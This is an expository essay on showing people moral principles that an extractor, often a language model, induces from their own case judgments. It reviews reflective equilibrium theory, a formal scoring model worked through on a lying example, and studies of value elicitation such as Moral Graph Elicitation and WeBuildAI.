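# Showing people principles induced from their own case judgments

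## The procedure and the question it raises

An induced moral principle is a general statement about right and wrong that someone else writes to fit a person's judgments about particular cases. Philosophers have long done something similar with their own judgments, looking for a rule that underlies the ones they are most sure of. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make this easy to do for anyone. A person judges a few situations, a model writes a principle that fits those judgments, and the person says whether they accept it.

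It is hard to tell whether a person who says "yes" to a principle already held that view or adopted it because it was fluently worded. No one appears to have published a study of the whole procedure with moral principles, so the evidence comes from studies of its parts.

### From verdicts to a principle

The procedure begins with case verdicts, which are a person's judgments about what is right, wrong or permissible in particular described situations. One such verdict is that a seller did wrong to hide a car's crash history. The person gives these verdicts before seeing any principle. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls likewise admitted only judgments that people had reached without consciously applying a principle, because verdicts produced by a principle cannot fairly test it.

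An extractor, which may be a language model, a statistical model or a researcher, then writes the principle. A principle is a general moral statement that implies verdicts about many cases, including cases the person has never considered. Rawls called the goal of this step "explication", by which he meant a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them consistently to the same verdicts, case by case. He had in mind the settled judgments of many people and expected individual quirks to cancel out across them, which can't happen with one person judging eight cases.

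Next, the person reads the principle and says whether they endorse it, meaning that they accept it as their own view. Someone records the answer, and the person may then revise the verdicts, the principle or neither. One round of inducing, showing and revising is a cycle, and a second cycle can start from the revised verdicts.

Working software already covers most of these steps. In *PolicyCraft* (2024), a tool for groups that write their own rules, a user picks cases and marks each one as allowed or disallowed. The tool prompts a language model to propose a policy of a few sentences that gives those results, and the user edits the text or types instructions for another draft. The redrafting prompt instructs the model to revise the policy only slightly, so the first draft keeps some influence on the final text even when the user objects to it. An earlier tool, *ConstitutionMaker* (2023),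 let users praise, criticise or rewrite a chatbot's replies and turned that feedback into written principles. The 14 professionals who tried it felt it helped them put their intuitions into words. In both tools, though, the user is writing a rule for a community or a chatbot to follow rather than stating what they themselves believe about right and wrong.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) describes the extraction step in more detail, using records of people choosing the better of two chatbot replies. A model looks at a sample of the choices and proposes 400 candidate principles, which a clustering program cuts to 100. A model then applies each candidate to each pair of replies and votes for one reply, the other, or "not applicable". A principle's coverage is the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy is the share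 of those pairs on which its vote matches the human choice. An algorithm builds a list of 30 principles by repeatedly adding the one that most improves the list's majority vote. A model then uses the list to predict choices that were not used to build it. The same steps would work for moral cases.

### Eight verdicts about lying

For example, a person might judge eight lies. They condemn four lies told for gain, permit two that protect someone from violence, permit a white lie about a gift, and condemn a lie told to a dying patient to spare the patient distress. The table compares these verdicts with two principles that an extractor might produce.

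| Case | The person's verdict | "Lying is permissible only to prevent serious harm" | "Lying is wrong when it withholds what someone has a right to know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lies for gain | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Two lies to protect someone from violence | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible: the attacker has no right to know |
| White lie about a gift | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible: the giver has no right to know |
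| Lie to a dying patient | Wrong | Wrong, if distress is not serious harm | Wrong: the patient has a right to know |

The serious-harm principle fits seven of the eight verdicts but conflicts with the gift verdict, which gives some reason to reconsider that verdict. The right-to-know principle fits all eight, so it gives no reason to reconsider any of them.

Both scores in the table depend on treating each principle as a complete test, as most readers probably would. Read strictly, "permissible only to prevent serious harm" does not imply that every harm-preventing lie is permissible, and "wrong when" leaves open whether other lies are wrong. On the strict reading, the serious-harm principle settles six cases and gets five right, while the right-to-know principle settles five and gets them all right. Readers must also decide what counts as "a right to know". Someone who thinks a friend deserves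 an honest answer about a present would count the gift case against the principle.

The person's verdicts do not determine which principle they will see. An extractor that maximises fit will offer the right-to-know principle, and one that favours plainer terms may offer the serious-harm principle. The extractor's choice affects far more than the gift case. Suppose a neighbour asks a woman why she was at the hospital, and she invents a story to keep a minor illness private. Her lie is wrong under the serious-harm principle but permissible under the right-to-know principle.

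Different principles can also fit real data about equally well. Clifford and colleagues ran two models, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, on one dataset of human choices. The two lists of principles predicted unseen choices with 65.7% and 66.0% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, yet they had little in common. DeepSeek's list leaned towards personal matters, such as showing that one understands the user's concern, and GPT-4o-mini's towards practical ones, such as inviting the user to say more or giving advice on cash flow. The researchers picked this pair because the scores were so close, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. Both lists also fail to predict about a third of the choices, which makes it easier for rival explanations to fit equally well. The lying example suggests that rival explanations can remain even when the fit is nearly perfect, at least with so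 few cases.

Two readers can also interpret the same wording differently. When two different models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which reply it favoured 72% of the time, compared with 80.5% for repeated runs of a single model. A person who accepts the right-to-know principle may therefore be accepting a different rule from the one a model later applies.

### Four responses

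Suppose the extractor offers the serious-harm principle. The person can respond in four ways:

- Accept it and change the gift verdict. The white lie was wrong after all, and habit had excused it. This is case revision.
- Accept it and leave the gift verdict alone. The person now holds a principle and a verdict that conflict, perhaps without noticing.
- Amend it. "Lying is permissible only to prevent serious harm or to spare feelings over something trivial" fits all eight verdicts, since a fatal illness is not trivial. This is principle revision.
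- Reject it and keep all eight verdicts, which is also a form of principle revision.

A study that reports only an acceptance rate doesn't distinguish people who changed their minds about the gift from people who never saw a problem. Endorsement is informed when the person knows what the principle implies, how the extractor arrived at it and what the alternatives were. A bare "yes" to the serious-harm principle doesn't show that the person knows any of these things.

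The idea that either the principle or the judgments may be revised comes from the philosophy of reflective equilibrium. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of inference and particular inferences together, by correcting each in light of the other. Rawls applied this idea to ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. The term refers both to the state in which a person's verdicts, principles and background beliefs fit together after such mutual adjustment and to the method of seeking that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry describes judgments as expressing a person's moral outlook and principles as "candidate representations" of it, which is a fair description of an induced principle. A Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), describes the method in five steps but leaves open whether to revise the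 judgments or the principles when they conflict. Philosophers have since proposed formal conditions on a good revision. The handout also quotes Rawls's remark that people may want to change their judgments even when the principles fit them perfectly. So the right-to-know principle could still lead the person to reconsider their judgments, even though it conflicts with nothing they said.

### Two readings of a "yes"

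Suppose someone accepts the serious-harm principle and withdraws the gift verdict. On the discovery reading, they have learned that the principle already guided their judgments, and seeing it written down helped them notice a mistake. On the influence reading, the extractor led them to change their view. Influence means a change in what a person accepts that depends on the extractor or the presentation, and not on the person's own verdicts and reasons.

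We cannot decide between these readings by checking how well a principle fits the verdicts. Rawls says in the *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* that an explication is not a theory of what actually caused the judgments. Conscious use of the principles only has to be able to produce the same judgments. The right-to-know principle and the amended serious-harm principle both pass that test on all eight verdicts, but they disagree about the woman who lies to her neighbour. This person was following at most one of them, and quite possibly neither.

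Both readings predict the change in the gift verdict, so that change can't distinguish them, but they differ in other predictions. If people are discovering their own view, they should prefer the induced principle to a decoy that wasn't derived from their verdicts, even when the decoy sounds just as good. They should accept a principle less readily the worse it fits their verdicts. The principle they accept should also predict verdicts they gave on other cases before seeing it. And if the extractor offers them a principle that isn't theirs, they should amend or reject it.

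If the extractor is leading people, they should accept decoys about as readily as induced principles, and their acceptance should depend on the wording and on how authoritative the source seems. Their later verdicts should also drift towards whichever principle they saw. For example, if two people gave the same eight verdicts, the one shown the serious-harm principle would come to condemn the lie to the neighbour, and the one shown the right-to-know principle would come to excuse it. How long people keep a principle is weaker evidence. A view they really held should outlast a passing impression, but people can also keep for years an idea that somebody talked them into.

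Some people will fit neither reading well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and calls such answers "non-attitudes". A person with no settled view about white lies has nothing to discover. The procedure might help them form a view by honest reflection, or it might just give them one, and their "yes" would look the same in both cases.

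An experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) gives good reason to take influence seriously. People interacted with a language model that researchers had set up to favour either deontological ethics, which judges acts by duties and rules, or utilitarian ethics, which judges them by their effect on overall welfare. Compared with a control group, the deontological model raised people's deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered their utilitarian inclination by 0.75. The utilitarian model raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67 standard deviations and left deontological inclination roughly unchanged. These effects are sizeable, but the principles came from the researchers rather than the participants' own verdicts, so the experiment leaves open whether a principle fitted to the person would move them more or less.

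Principles induced from people's own judgments might move them more, if people lower their guard when they feel understood. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then showed them the values that a model had inferred from the chats. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system's apparent understanding is used to mislead the user.

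### What depends on the answer

Some developers train language models on a "constitution", a written list of principles for the model's behaviour. Taking the principles from the public sounds fairer than leaving them to a company's staff, and inducing them from people's judgments about specific cases means people don't have to draft them. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends adjusting judgments and principles to fit each other for this purpose, partly because nobody then has to specify values perfectly in advance.

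*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces a method of gathering values called Moral Graph Elicitation and sets two requirements that bear on what a "yes" means. The values that guide a model should be legitimate, meaning that the people affected recognise and endorse them, and robust, meaning that a resourceful third party would find them hard to influence. A high acceptance rate is evidence of legitimacy on the discovery reading, but on the influence reading it is evidence that the process is not robust, with the extractor, or the company that runs it, as the third party.

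*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that if people's answers depend on how they are asked, different procedures will yield different constitutions, and a model may learn to satisfy principles that don't match what people value. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for a warm thank-you note for a scarf she dislikes. A model that strictly follows the serious-harm principle would decline to help her pretend, while one that follows the right-to-know principle would write the note. The person whose eight verdicts produced both principles had permitted that lie.

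Someone who sincerely says "yes" to a principle may be agreeing with it personally without endorsing it as a rule for AI. For example, they could hold themselves to the serious-harm principle and still not want a chatbot to apply it to everybody else. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asked 50 people separately whether they personally agreed with a generated principle and whether it would be appropriate for governing AI behaviour for the general US population, though the principles were not induced from their own verdicts.

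## What reflective equilibrium asks of a revision

Someone who withdraws the gift verdict after reading the serious-harm principle may have reflected well or may simply have given in. Defenders of reflective equilibrium judge the revision by how the person reached it, regardless of whether they kept the verdict or the principle. They ask whether the person could just as well have changed the principle, whether they compared it with rival principles, and whether they had any reason to accept it besides its fit with their own verdicts.

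### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Rawls described two versions of the method, and the philosopher Norman Daniels developed the distinction. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match their initial judgments and changes only the few judgments that don't fit. In wide reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about such things as psychology, society or what a person is. Rawls and Daniels both favoured the wide version. Rawls thought that people should ideally consider every principle to which their judgments might plausibly conform, though he doubted that anyone could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he compared his own principles of justice with only a few familiar alternatives.

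Showing someone one principle fitted to eight verdicts is a narrow form of reflective equilibrium. Designers could make the procedure wide by also showing the person rival principles and arguments.

Philosophers disagree about which judgments should count at the start. Rawls wanted judgments from people who are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer, and he was willing to discard any made with hesitation. Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence makes a judgment likely to be abandoned later but is no reason to exclude it beforehand. In the lying example, if the person hesitated over the white lie, Rawls could have set that verdict aside, and the serious-harm principle would then fit all seven that remain. The extractor can't take hesitation into account because a bare list of verdicts doesn't record it.

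They also disagree about how much weight initial judgments keep once reflection begins. Catherine Elgin presumes in their favour, so a person needs a reason to abandon one. Michael DePaul allows something closer to a conversion, in which a person rejects much of what they started with. On both views a person may drop the gift verdict, but on Elgin's they can't drop it merely because the result is tidier.

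Daniels added an independence constraint, under which a background theory supports a principle only if the person has grounds for the theory that are to some degree separate from the verdicts the principle already fits. Suppose the person believes that patients are entitled to the truth about their own bodies because they have to make decisions about treatment. That belief gives the right-to-know principle some support beyond its fit with the verdicts. But if the person decides who has a "right to know" by asking whether the lie seems wrong, the principle will fit every verdict they give, and that fit will not be evidence for it.

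### A model with numbers

Most descriptions of reflective equilibrium leave it unclear how to trade these demands against each other. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a version exact enough for a computer to run. A simulated person has commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The sentences come from a fixed pool, and the researchers specify in advance which sentences imply which others. An "achievement function" then scores every combination of commitments and theory:

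Score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The researchers used these weights in their examples and found that a range of nearby weights gave the same results. Each criterion runs from 0 to 1:

- **Account** is the match between the theory and the commitments. Count 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each thing the theory implies that the person hasn't accepted. Divide the total by the size of the pool, square it, and subtract it from 1.
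- **Systematicity** rewards theories that imply a lot from a few principles. Take the number of principles minus one, divide by the number of sentences the theory implies (including the principles themselves), square it, and subtract it from 1.
- **Faithfulness** compares the person's present commitments with their initial ones. Count 1 for each initial commitment they have dropped or reversed and nothing for new ones, then divide, square and subtract as for account.

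Because of the squaring, a first mismatch costs very little and each further one costs more.

The simulated person begins with initial commitments and picks the theory that scores highest given them. They then pick the commitments that score highest given that theory, and keep alternating until nothing changes. The score never falls and the pool is finite, so the process always stops. The researchers call the result a full equilibrium if no other state scores higher and the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else.

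### Scoring the two principles about lying

In the lying example, the pool can hold the eight verdicts and the two principles, ten sentences in all. If each principle is a complete test, it settles all eight cases and rules out the other principle, since the two give different verdicts on the gift.

The right-to-know principle has a mismatch of 0.6 with the person's eight original verdicts. The person has not yet accepted the principle or the rejection of its rival, and each adds 0.3. The serious-harm principle has a mismatch of 1.6 because it also contradicts the gift verdict. The last column of the table shows the results with the weights for account and faithfulness swapped.

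| State | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score | Score with weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-know, before the person accepts it | 0.9964 | 1 | 1 | 0.9987 | 0.9996 |
| Serious-harm, before the person accepts it | 0.9744 | 1 | 1 | 0.9910 | 0.9974 |
| Right-to-know accepted, all verdicts kept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Serious-harm accepted, gift verdict kept | 0.9900 | 1 | 1 | 0.9965 | 0.9990 |
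| Serious-harm accepted, gift verdict reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.9900 | 0.9990 | 0.9965 |

The right-to-know principle does better than the serious-harm principle on account and ties with it on everything else, so it wins under any weighting that gives account some weight. The person accepts it and keeps all eight verdicts.

If the person sees only the serious-harm principle and accepts it, whether they should keep the gift verdict depends on the weights. Keeping it lowers account by 0.01, and reversing it lowers faithfulness by the same amount. With account weighted at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10, the person should reverse the verdict. If the weights were swapped, they should keep it and tolerate the contradiction.

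They could also amend the principle to allow lies that spare feelings over something trivial. The amended version is still one sentence, so the model treats it as one principle and gives it a perfect score. That score is too high, since anyone could rescue any verdict by adding a clause. Beisbart and colleagues accept that their measure ignores how complicated each principle is, and they suggest keeping complicated ones out of the pool.

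Another option is to count the exception as a second principle. The pool then has eleven sentences: the eight verdicts, the original principle and the two parts of the amended one. Amending the principle now lowers systematicity by about 0.008, and reversing the gift verdict lowers faithfulness by exactly the same amount. Systematicity has the larger weight, so reversing the verdict scores higher, at 0.9992 compared with 0.9955 for amending the principle. If faithfulness had the larger weight, amending the principle would score higher.

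On the strict reading of the principles, the two tie, because the model penalizes the serious-harm principle, which contradicts one verdict and leaves two open, as much as the right-to-know principle, which leaves three open. Most people would probably think it worse for a principle to contradict a verdict than to leave it open.

In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants. They point out in their *Summary* that every theory with a single principle gets the same systematicity score, however many cases it covers. A rule about all lies therefore scores no higher than a rule about lies to dying patients. Two of their variants leave out the squaring, which changes how many verdicts a person should reverse. Suppose a person had settled on the serious-harm principle, and it contradicted four of their verdicts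 instead of one. Under the original formula and weights, they should reverse three and keep the fourth, because the penalty for one remaining mismatch is so small. Without the squaring, they should reverse all four.

Nobody has shown which weights are right. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether the method itself fixes them, whether they vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose them. If each person may choose, keeping the gift verdict and reversing it can both be reasonable, and an observer can't tell from the choice alone whether someone reflected well. The model is a proposal about how people ought to revise their views, so experiments are needed to find out how they actually do it.

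### Different starting points

In one set of runs, Beisbart and colleagues used a pool of seven sentences with two rival principles. The simulated person began with five commitments. Each principle implied three of them, contradicted one and left one open. Two equilibria were equally good, and a random choice decided which one the person reached. Either way, the person lost two of the five initial commitments. When the researchers reversed just one initial commitment, only one of the principles remained a possible outcome.

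They then ran the process from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95% of the runs, it reached a state that was at least as good as any other, given the person's initial commitments. When they varied the weights instead, the figure was 88%. So the process usually finds the best available answer for one person, but two simulated people who start with different commitments tend to reach different equilibria, though on average these are slightly closer together than their starting points. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a separate model of a whole community and found it surprisingly hard for its members to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though each member reached one.

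Rawls allowed that one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of reflection could affect where they end up. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, thinks two conflicting views can be equally justified. If so, someone who accepts a principle after careful thought might have accepted a different one after equally careful thought. An extractor could therefore influence which principle they accept without leading them into a mistake.

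### When someone else supplies the principle

The simulated person compares every consistent theory in the pool before choosing one. A person using an extractor compares only what the extractor offers, and the lying example shows how much this can matter. If the extractor offers only the serious-harm principle, and the person accepts it and reverses the gift verdict, their score is 0.9990.

Now suppose they see the right-to-know principle for the first time. It contradicts their new verdict on the gift, the serious-harm principle, and the rejection of the right-to-know principle that comes with accepting the serious-harm principle. Its account falls to 0.91 and its total score to 0.9675, so they reject it. Had they seen it first, they would have accepted it, kept all eight verdicts and scored 1. They followed the model's rules at each step, but what they believe still depends on the order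 in which they saw the principles.

Nobody carries out a perfect search, so it would be unfair to compare this with one. Freivogel and Cacean cite a reconstruction of a well-known philosophical article on trolley cases that needs 25 sentences. Someone who revised their commitments by checking every possible set would have to consider roughly 850 billion sets at each step. When Freivogel and Cacean let the simulated person change only one sentence at a time, the process found the best state less often as the pool of sentences grew. People have always taken shortcuts of this kind, but when they use an extractor, someone else chooses the shortcut.

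An extractor could also widen the search. Many people would never think of the right-to-know principle on their own. Methods like the one Clifford and colleagues used generate hundreds of candidates, so a designer would have plenty of rival principles to choose from. The designer could show the person two of them together, along with a case where they conflict, such as the woman who lies to her neighbour about the hospital. This would remove the effect of order in this example and come much closer to what Rawls asked for.

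An extractor whose only goal is account doesn't need to write a general principle. Beisbart and colleagues show that when account has all the weight and the initial commitments are consistent, the best theory is the list of those commitments. For the eight lies, a list of the eight verdicts would beat either principle. A principle is worth showing to someone because it goes beyond their verdicts, which is also why they need a reason other than fit to believe it. A language model can write an argument for the principle it has just produced, but if the argument draws on the same eight verdicts, it fails Daniels's independence constraint and gives no further reason to believe the principle.

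Alice Baderin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, values the public's judgments about cases because, unlike philosophers' judgments, they are independent of principles. A person's first eight verdicts have that independence, but if the cycle is repeated, the verdicts they give after accepting an induced principle may not. A good fit between principle and verdicts in the second cycle is therefore weaker evidence than the same fit in the first, and the person's views could drift over many cycles.

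### Coherence among bad judgments

Suppose someone thinks the four lies for gain are fine and the other four lies are wrong. The principle "A lie is permissible exactly when the liar profits from it" fits all eight verdicts, and once the person accepts it, they score a perfect 1. The achievement function does not depend on whether the verdicts are any good.

Critics of reflective equilibrium have long objected that the judgments it starts from may not be trustworthy. Richard Brandt argued that the method's defenders had given no reason to think that a person's firmest judgments are the most credible, so the result could be a coherent fiction. He and R. M. Hare worried that people would be organising their prejudices. Peter Singer cited the finding that people respond differently to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley and to diverting the trolley with a switch, even when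 the same number die. He suggested that the difference comes from an evolved aversion to close-up violence, and that this origin has no moral significance. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the starker case of someone whose considered judgment is that killing at random is morally required, and concluded that only justified judgments should enter the process.

Defenders reply that the process is supposed to deal with bad judgments as it goes along. In wide equilibrium, Singer's evolutionary story is a background theory, so someone who finds it convincing can revise their verdict on the footbridge. Knight doubts that people should have to justify their judgments before they start, because evidence can be thin even for moral judgments they hold firmly. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method doesn't need even Rawls's mild filter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares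 the person committed to random killing to a creationist who follows scientific procedure and still reaches unreasonable conclusions, which we wouldn't usually blame on the procedure.

Singer thinks a method that can absorb every criticism in this way is close to empty. Scanlon replies that it still excludes the idea that we can decide in advance that a class of judgments is justified or inadmissible. That seems right, but the method still guides people only as well as the theories and arguments they bring to it.

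The replies all rely on wide equilibrium, so they do little to help a procedure in which someone reads one principle and answers yes or no. Even wide equilibrium may correct less than its defenders hope. They suggest that people who learn about order and framing effects can compensate for them, but Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that professional philosophers were vulnerable to both effects, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced them.

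The objection, though, is about whether a principle is justified, and a person can hold an unjustified view that is entirely their own. The liar who approves of profit may recognise his induced principle as exactly what he believes, but that doesn't settle whether his endorsement would give it any authority.

### Proposals to use the method with AI

*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) proposes combining wide reflective equilibrium with software agents that can reflect on their own operation. The proposal concerns decision support in general and doesn't focus on language models.

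Matthew Brophy's *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* applies reflective equilibrium to the training of language models. He treats the raw text that a model learns from as analogous to unfiltered moral intuitions, and people's ratings of its answers as analogous to considered judgments. His main criticism is that revision runs in one direction. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model criticises and rewrites its answers to fit its constitution. Brophy argues that the constitution should also change when it conflicts with firm judgments about cases. He suggests several ways to allow for this, such as having models with different moral outlooks debate each other, or prompting a model to report whether its response to a type of case has changed and why a reasonable agent might revise their view.

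Brophy also says the comparison is limited, because a model's "judgments" are outputs and its "principles" are patterns in its parameters, so the people who design the system have to do the actual reflecting. In his proposal, developers seek an equilibrium for a model, whereas a person who is shown a principle induced from their own verdicts seeks one for themselves with a model's help.

Both works argue for a way of designing AI systems. Neither tests whether people who see a principle weigh it against rival principles or revise it when it conflicts with a verdict they are sure of.

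## Studies that ask people whether the values shown to them are theirs

Several research groups have described people's values back to them, or shown them a model of their own choices, and asked whether it was right. Most people said yes. In the largest trial, about nine in ten felt well represented. In a much smaller one, two-thirds preferred a model learned from their choices to rules they had written themselves. But none of these studies deliberately offered people a plausible description that wasn't theirs, so we don't know how many would have accepted that too.

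### Values cards

Klingefjord and colleagues tested Moral Graph Elicitation on a sample of 500 people that matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions for ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider when it answers.

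People often reply to such a question with a rule or a slogan, so the researchers instructed the chatbot to look for the value behind it. The chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects, ask for a story about a time when the participant lived by the value, or ask about someone the participant admires. The researchers define a value as a set of criteria that a person pays attention to when choosing, and that matter to them as more than a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion is a value.

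GPT-4 wrote the criteria up as a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with a card. The process took a median of 15 minutes.

Many participants accepted a card that GPT-4 had first written for someone else. Before showing a new card, the system looked for a similar one among those already collected. If a prompt classified the two as expressing the same value, the participant saw the existing card and said how well it represented what they cared about. Of the participants asked about these merged values, 95% felt well represented. The final collection held 85 values, or roughly one for every six participants. A person can therefore recognise a card as theirs when its wording came from a stranger's interview. Because people do share values, this may be what a good matching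 system should produce.

Another step hints at how people respond to cards that aren't presented as theirs. Participants saw six cards from the pool, which the system had picked partly for their similarity to the participant's own value, and selected the ones they thought would be wise to apply to their question. They selected 38.2% of the cards from the same question and 38.3% of those from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take the match between these figures as evidence that the values generalise. Both figures are also strikingly low, given that the same people nearly always accepted a single card as their own. The way the cards were presented may explain some of this gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the system matched the single cards more strictly and the two steps asked different questions.

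A person can accept a card without fully agreeing with it, as one published transcript shows. A participant opposed to abortion received a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant agreed only if the user was a Christian, saying that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate their own. The chatbot asked whether they would be satisfied with the card as it was, and they said no. It then asked them to think only of their own conversations with ChatGPT, and they replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked them for submitting their value. The transcript shows no revised card, and the card they had seen did not include the exception they had stated three times.

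### Stories about growing wiser

Participants then compared values. GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moves from one value to another, such as a parent who used to instil discipline and now tries to spark a child's curiosity. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When most participants said yes, the researchers drew a link from the first value to the second. The resulting 100 links make up the "moral graph". The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm first used for web pages, which gives a value more credit for beating a highly ranked value than a low-ranked one.

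Afterwards the researchers showed participants their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. They asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% said it had. In an appendix, the researchers instead describe 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorse the winning value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because someone can think the outcome was fair and still prefer their own value. The main text describes what participants saw and were asked, so the figure is best read as a judgment about fairness.

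The researchers also warn that the stories may carry GPT-4's biases, and they hope to replace them with real stories from participants' conversations. Their prompts ask for stories in which the change looks like a gain in wisdom, and they say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. Until someone tests this, for instance by writing an equally persuasive story in which the parent moves from curiosity to discipline, we can't tell from the votes whether people were judging the two values or the story.

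For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two trials of Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for drafting a constitution with public input. Participants write short statements about how an AI should behave and vote on one another's statements on the website Pol.is. Each trial had 300 participants who matched the US population. One repeated Anthropic's original question about rules for a chatbot, and the other used the abortion question. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question, including whether people's submissions expressed what they cared about.

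This is good evidence that people preferred the process, but weaker evidence about the cards, because the two methods differ in many ways. One group had a long conversation about their own lives with a chatbot that repeatedly thanked them, while the other voted on a list of comments. People might feel better represented after the conversation even if the resulting card were mediocre.

An earlier account of the same trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, adds that 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. They could have said this because they saw more clearly what they already valued, as the discovery reading holds, or because their thinking had just changed. The institute expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike, since participants judged only the process and had never used a model trained on the result.

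### A learned model against one's own rules

Moral Graph Elicitation starts from an interview, so it doesn't test whether people accept something fitted to their verdicts on cases. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a study of food donations, comes closer. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that serve people in need. Its staff decide who gets each donation, and sending food where the need is greatest can mean a longer drive for a volunteer. The researchers asked 23 staff members, donors, volunteers and recipients how an algorithm should make these decisions.

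In the first session, participants saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which of each pair should get a donation. The recipients differed in eight factors, such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since their last donation. A program used the choices to fit a model for each participant:

Score = β₁ × factor 1 + β₂ × factor 2 + … + β₈ × factor 8

Each β weights a factor by how much it seemed to matter to that person, and the model favours the recipient with the higher score. In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules for the same factors, tried them on a few pairs and adjusted them. Thirteen then judged another 50 to 100 pairs so the program could retrain their models.

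In the third session, a researcher showed each participant both models as graphs, labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y". From a new set of 50 pairs, they went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. The participant then chose the model that better represented their thinking, and afterwards learned which was which. Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

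The learned models also predicted the fresh choices somewhat better, matching an average of 83% of them across the 14 people with complete data, compared with 78% for the written rules. Some participants said the learned model weighed the factors with more nuance. Four of the five who chose their own rules said those rules were better at weighing what mattered and ignoring what didn't. For instance, a learned model might give steadily more weight to larger organisations when the participant thought size was irrelevant.

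The comparison was not entirely fair. Many participants built the learned model last, after writing their rules, so it reflected their most recent thinking. Some might have chosen it because their views had changed, not because a model learned from cases describes people better than rules do.

Two participants had different ideas of what makes a model theirs. One, who worked for a recipient organisation, chose his written rules although they matched 76% of his fresh choices and the learned model matched 90%. He didn't trust his answers to the pairs and thought that policy should come from principles. The other, a staff member at 412 Food Rescue, liked the ideal of favouring poorer areas, as her rules did, but chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. She might have chosen her rules if the researchers had asked which model she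 would like to live up to.

The study also recorded something close to reflective equilibrium, which Lee and colleagues name as one of their aims. A volunteer noticed that they had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing rules, they decided that size shouldn't matter, then used the new pairs to check whether they could stick to that. The volunteer was revising their case judgments to fit a principle, but one they had written themselves rather than one suggested by an extractor.

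### Kidney allocation

Researchers have fitted many models to people's views on who should receive a donated kidney, but none appears to have shown people the model of their own choices and asked whether they accepted it. The closest work is an interview study by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, in which 20 members of the US public chose between pairs of patients and explained their reasons.

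Half of the participants treated some feature of the patients in a way that a simple weighted sum can't capture. For example, a person might ignore a patient's age below 60 but weigh it heavily above that. A model like the ones in the food study could still predict most of that person's choices, and the person could reasonably accept its predictions but deny that it describes how they decide.

Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. So some people revise their views just from talking through cases with someone. If a fifth of the people shown an induced principle then changed a verdict, that alone wouldn't show that the principle had any effect.

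### The closest study to a direct test

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) showed people written inferences drawn from their moral choices and let them correct those inferences. The study gave 450 people 20 choices between actions taken from everyday moral dilemmas and asked which was "more ethical or understandable". A language model had already identified ten dimensions on which such actions differ, including moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and respect for tradition.

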